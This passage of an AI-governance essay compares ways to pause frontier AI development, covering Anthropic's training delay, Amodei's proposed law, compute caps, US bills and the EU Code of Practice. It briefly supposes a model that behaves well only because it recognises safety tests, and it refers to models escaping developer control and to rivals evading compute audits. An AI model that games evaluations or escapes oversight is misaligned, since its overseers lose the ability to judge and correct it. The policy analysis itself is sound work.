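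This benefit depends on what Anthropic can finish in time. Six weeks may be enough to close known security gaps or filter the training data better. It is very unlikely to be enough for the research that Hubinger's final gate requires, or for the defences against top state attackers that Greenblatt thought would take more than four years.

The delay might also influence other companies. Johnson took it as an attempt to nudge them to call for a larger halt, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to show by example that responsible practices are possible. Unlike Irving's trial pause, the delay does not depend on rivals following, but it could still show them that they can afford one. Karnofsky had feared in February that a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money, but Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after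 the announcement. Investors may have thought that six weeks would cost the company little, and they might react differently to a delay of a year.

In the first days, Google DeepMind showed no sign of following the example. The day before the essay appeared, the company had credited a large improvement in its Gemini models to AI that helps improve itself.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz doubted the strategy behind the example. He wrote that Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He saw some truth in this, since careless developers can make the risks much worse and safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thought that even the best practices Anthropic offers as an example are "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that by racing to build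 it the company encourages others to race too. He also observed that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

If he is right about the practices, the training delay's standard is a bigger weakness than its length. Anthropic could extend the delay until it was fully satisfied and still begin training a model it did not know how to make safe.

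## Conditional pauses imposed by law

If a law imposed the pause, a government would decide what triggers it, and the developer could not resume until a regulator or an outside auditor judged its safeguards adequate. Hubinger and Christiano both hoped in 2023 that company policies would lead to rules of this kind.

A law also binds a developer's rivals. Anthropic's main remaining promise to delay expires when the company loses its lead, but a domestic rival that has to pass the same test can't take the lead by skipping it. A careful company then has much less need for a competitor clause, and it can admit that its model is dangerous without losing customers to a less candid rival.

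A purely American rule would not bind foreign developers, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that it would slow Chinese companies too. They train their own models partly on the outputs of American ones, and they could steal only the algorithms that American companies had already developed. That seems right as long as China is following closely behind, but the effect would weaken as Chinese companies made more of their own discoveries.

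A regulator doesn't profit from the sale of a model, but it may lack the expertise to judge the model, depend on the company for evidence, or face political pressure to keep the national industry ahead. Companies can also lobby over the rules before they become law. In the second half of 2026, the debate was about "pacing" the frontier, which means deliberately choosing how fast AI development proceeds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing would involve, and expected policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless somebody worked out a better one first.

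### Amodei's rule

In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed that a federal AI law include at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check from inside each company that its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

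His preferred form of pacing, which Lifland quotes, would stop companies from training or deploying a model past certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. This is the same as the conditional pause of 2023, except that the government would impose it instead of the developer.

Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if officials judged the risk to the public unacceptable. He said these decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

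Unlike a limit that applies equally to everyone, a rule of this type rewards safety work, because developers with better safeguards can resume sooner. The rule also fits Amodei's view that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. If one company satisfied the regulator and resumed, its rivals would have a strong reason to copy what it had done. But the reward goes to whoever convinces the regulator, so it helps only to the extent that the regulator can tell whether a model is safe or just presented well.

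Amodei's two descriptions also imply different burdens of proof. The developer has to show that safeguards have improved if a model stays blocked until then, whereas the government has to show that the risk is unacceptable if that is its basis for blocking a model. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Claude Opus 4, the developer would have to stop under the first description but could continue under the second.

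In October, Anthropic had favoured the second. It had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have had to register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies they evaluated could have paid them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

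A conditional pause is supposed to start before a model becomes dangerous, which is why Anthropic's first policy had a safety buffer. A regulator that must show that disaster is imminent cannot act on an early warning. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the main bill then before Congress. He thought the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

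The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In November, Amodei took a tougher position. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Liability matters when a pause ends, because a developer that could still be sued after the regulator cleared its model would have a reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

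### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. At the mundane end of the spectrum he described, companies have for years used AI for tasks such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end, a future model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor might do the same. He thought AI could not yet do this but might soon, and that any company that let it happen would be acting dangerously.

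He suggested a waiting period to separate the two. A company that built a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a short, voluntary version.

The AI Futures Project liked the idea but wanted a longer wait. In its model, a 60–90 day wait would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are about four or five times its estimates for the 14-day trial, so they grow roughly in proportion to the wait.

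The estimate assumes that the waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, assumptions Lifland called generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the wait by upgrading its model in many small steps, unless the law compared each upgrade with the last model to complete a waiting period.

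By default, the wait ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. If an agency refused to end the wait until it saw evidence that the model was safe, the wait would become a conditional pause, with the same difficulty as Amodei's other rule.

### The case against a safety-based exit

The AI Futures Project thinks that difficulty is severe enough to rule out the whole approach for now. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, it published Westover's (2026) *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover argues against a system in which a company must show convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under this system, if outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

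Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover infers that real safety cases will be complicated and controversial, and that auditors will have to judge them without agreed principles. The pressure to continue will be enormous, because companies have much to gain from a favourable verdict and auditors who doubt a model will often lack decisive evidence against it. Westover expects most models to pass, so companies would continue much as before, but with official approval.

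He adds that regulators could treat two equally safe companies differently, because legislators cannot write a clear standard for a good case. Regulators might also block a safe model for too long, which would delay its benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. This concern is consistent with his fear that auditors will be too lenient, because a judgement made without a reliable method can be wrong in either direction.

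The other half of Westover's argument would hold even if safety tests were perfect. He imagines a magic box that could tell whether deploying a model in a particular way would cause direct harm, and gives several reasons why blocking only the deployments it condemned would still be a mistake:

- Thieves could take the algorithms a company had discovered and build the dangerous model themselves, even if the company never did.
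- A company that promises to stop later is hard to believe. One that slows down now pays a visible price, which makes it easier for others to agree to do the same.
- A pause with no set date might come as a surprise, with too little time left to negotiate an international agreement.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models, or running them on tests where they might misbehave. The public would then know less about what the best models can do.

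Some of this applies less to Amodei's rule than to the system Westover describes. Amodei would let the government block training as well as deployment, and he asks for better security and better behaviour. A regulator could therefore stop a company with poor security from training its next model. But under a threshold rule, the company can still make valuable discoveries and lose them before any model reaches the threshold.

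Westover thinks the evidence already shows that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. He cites the year's incidents, including security failures at Anthropic, and argues that the United States leads China by several months and can give up that lead to slow down. As a stopgap, he suggests barring companies from doing AI research with models less than six months old or with models made after January 2026, limiting the computing power used for AI research, or some combination. Companies would use the time to secure themselves against hostile states and do alignment work, while researchers developed a science of risk assessment and governments sought an international ban.

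### Capping computing power

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for limiting computing power. It would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research and move the rest to customers, safety research and misuse filters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

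In their example of a company without a cap, capability research takes 64% of computing power, customers 19% and other research 4%. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, a company that had to cut capability research from 64% to 15% would need a little over a year of growth to give it as much computing power as before. This calculation ignores everything else that affects progress, but it suggests why the delay might be about a year and does not keep growing. One of Westover's options is stricter in this respect, because it would limit research to 10% of a company's total spending on computing power at the end of 2026, however many chips the company bought later.

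Enforcing a cap requires counting the chips in use and classifying what they are used for. Under the proposal, companies would log the owner, chip type and hours used for every job they run. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The company would also describe a random sample of around 30 projects that it had not classified as capability research.

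Anything that makes models more capable counts towards the cap, even if it also makes them safer. Larsen and Dean concede that this is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. Interpretability research, for instance, might help engineers train a better model. A strict definition would restrict some of the research needed to make AI safe, while a loose one would give companies a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

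Dean and Larsen's longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) considers how companies might cheat, for example by using chips outside the audited total or misclassifying projects. It concludes that the basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the law allowed but still about a third of what it used before.

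The records would also be useful under other rules. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on what goes into AI research depends on them. For instance, a company could evade a waiting period by running its newest model on unmonitored chips.

Legislators could also set the cap before anyone knows which safety research will work. Gan tested simple rules that keep the shares constant and found that committing to them early had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capability. Such work is also the difficult case for the audit.

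A cap postpones the dispute about safety but does not settle it, because somebody eventually has to decide when to lift the cap. Larsen and Dean accept this and think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. If governments failed to do so, they would face the same decision a year later with much the same evidence.

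### When nobody can agree whether a model is safe

Suppose a developer has trained a model that passes a capability threshold. One team of evaluators thinks its safeguards are adequate. Another suspects that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, and no available method can settle the matter. The result depends on which rule is in force:

| Rule | While the evaluators disagree | What ends the restriction |
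|---|---|---|
| Company scaling policy | The developer's own officers decide | Their judgement, or a change to the policy |
| Threshold rule, developer must prove safety | The model stays blocked | Evidence that convinces the regulator |
| Threshold rule, government must prove danger | The developer continues | Nothing, as no restriction starts |
| Waiting period | The developer can sell the model but not use it to improve future frontier models | A date, unless the agency extends it |
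| 15% compute cap | The developer can use and sell the model, but builds the next one more slowly | A new law or a decision to lift the cap |

A cap therefore does nothing about the disputed model. If the suspicious team is right, the developer can release a dangerous model without breaking the law. The waiting period blocks one especially risky use of the model but still allows its release to customers. The only rule that reliably holds the model back is the one requiring the developer to prove it is safe, and that rule may also hold back a harmless model for years.

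The AI Futures Project does not reject the power to block models. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable with the present science of risk assessment, and he expects many huge problems. He still wants the government to have the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about what should slow development now. Westover's argument is stronger for models near the level of takeover, where no accepted safety case exists. Making the end of a pause depend on safety is more workable for theft and ordinary misuse, where testers can attack a safeguard and see whether it fails.

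### The bills before the US Congress

Three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration in Washington in early December 2026. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and risk assessments under uniform national standards, with heavier duties for larger developers. Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this version sets a federal floor and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

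Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline in November.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Their comparison covers the powers to block in more detail than the way out of a block, so two of the entries under "What lifts it" are inferences from the design of the bills:

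| Bill | What triggers a block | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government considers a model dangerous; there are no binding federal safety standards | Presumably, the government no longer considers it dangerous | The government, with tests by independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | An advanced model has no approval for release | Approval | The government, with tests by independent organisations |
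| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model fails government safety standards, seems unacceptably dangerous, or creates an emergency | Presumably, the model meets the standards or the emergency passes | The Commerce Secretary, with tests by government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act most clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its licensing system keeps a model off the market until the developer obtains approval, so disagreement among evaluators would tend to delay release. The revised FRONTIER Act puts more of the burden on the government. Without binding federal standards, a blocked developer would have no fixed requirements to meet, and the regulator could more easily show the favouritism that Westover fears.

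The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the pause that METR described. The government would write the safety standards and test models both before companies used them internally and before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs presented the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger is narrow, much like the one in Anthropic's October draft, but in this bill it supplements the standards rather than replacing them.

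The draft would also allow the AI Futures Project's approach. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier development. Those inputs include computing power, so CAISI could probably impose something like the 15% cap without a new law. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

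The draft's biggest weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. By then, Larsen and Dean's cap would have been running for a year and a half if it had started in January 2027. For most of that time, the government could issue orders in an emergency but could not hold a developer to a safety standard.

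None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could act sooner. In November, California officials had already proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union already has something like a resumption criterion. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers commit to define in advance which levels of risk they will accept for their most advanced models. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

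This covers both the start and the end of a pause, and unlike Anthropic's current policy, it has no general exception for a developer whose rivals are careless. But the developer still writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them, much as under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The developer must justify its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which is a stronger check than informing its own board.

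Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the AI Act also applies to companies that have not signed. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's claim that its safeguards are good enough, but it has no agreed test of a model's aims to use in place of safeguards.
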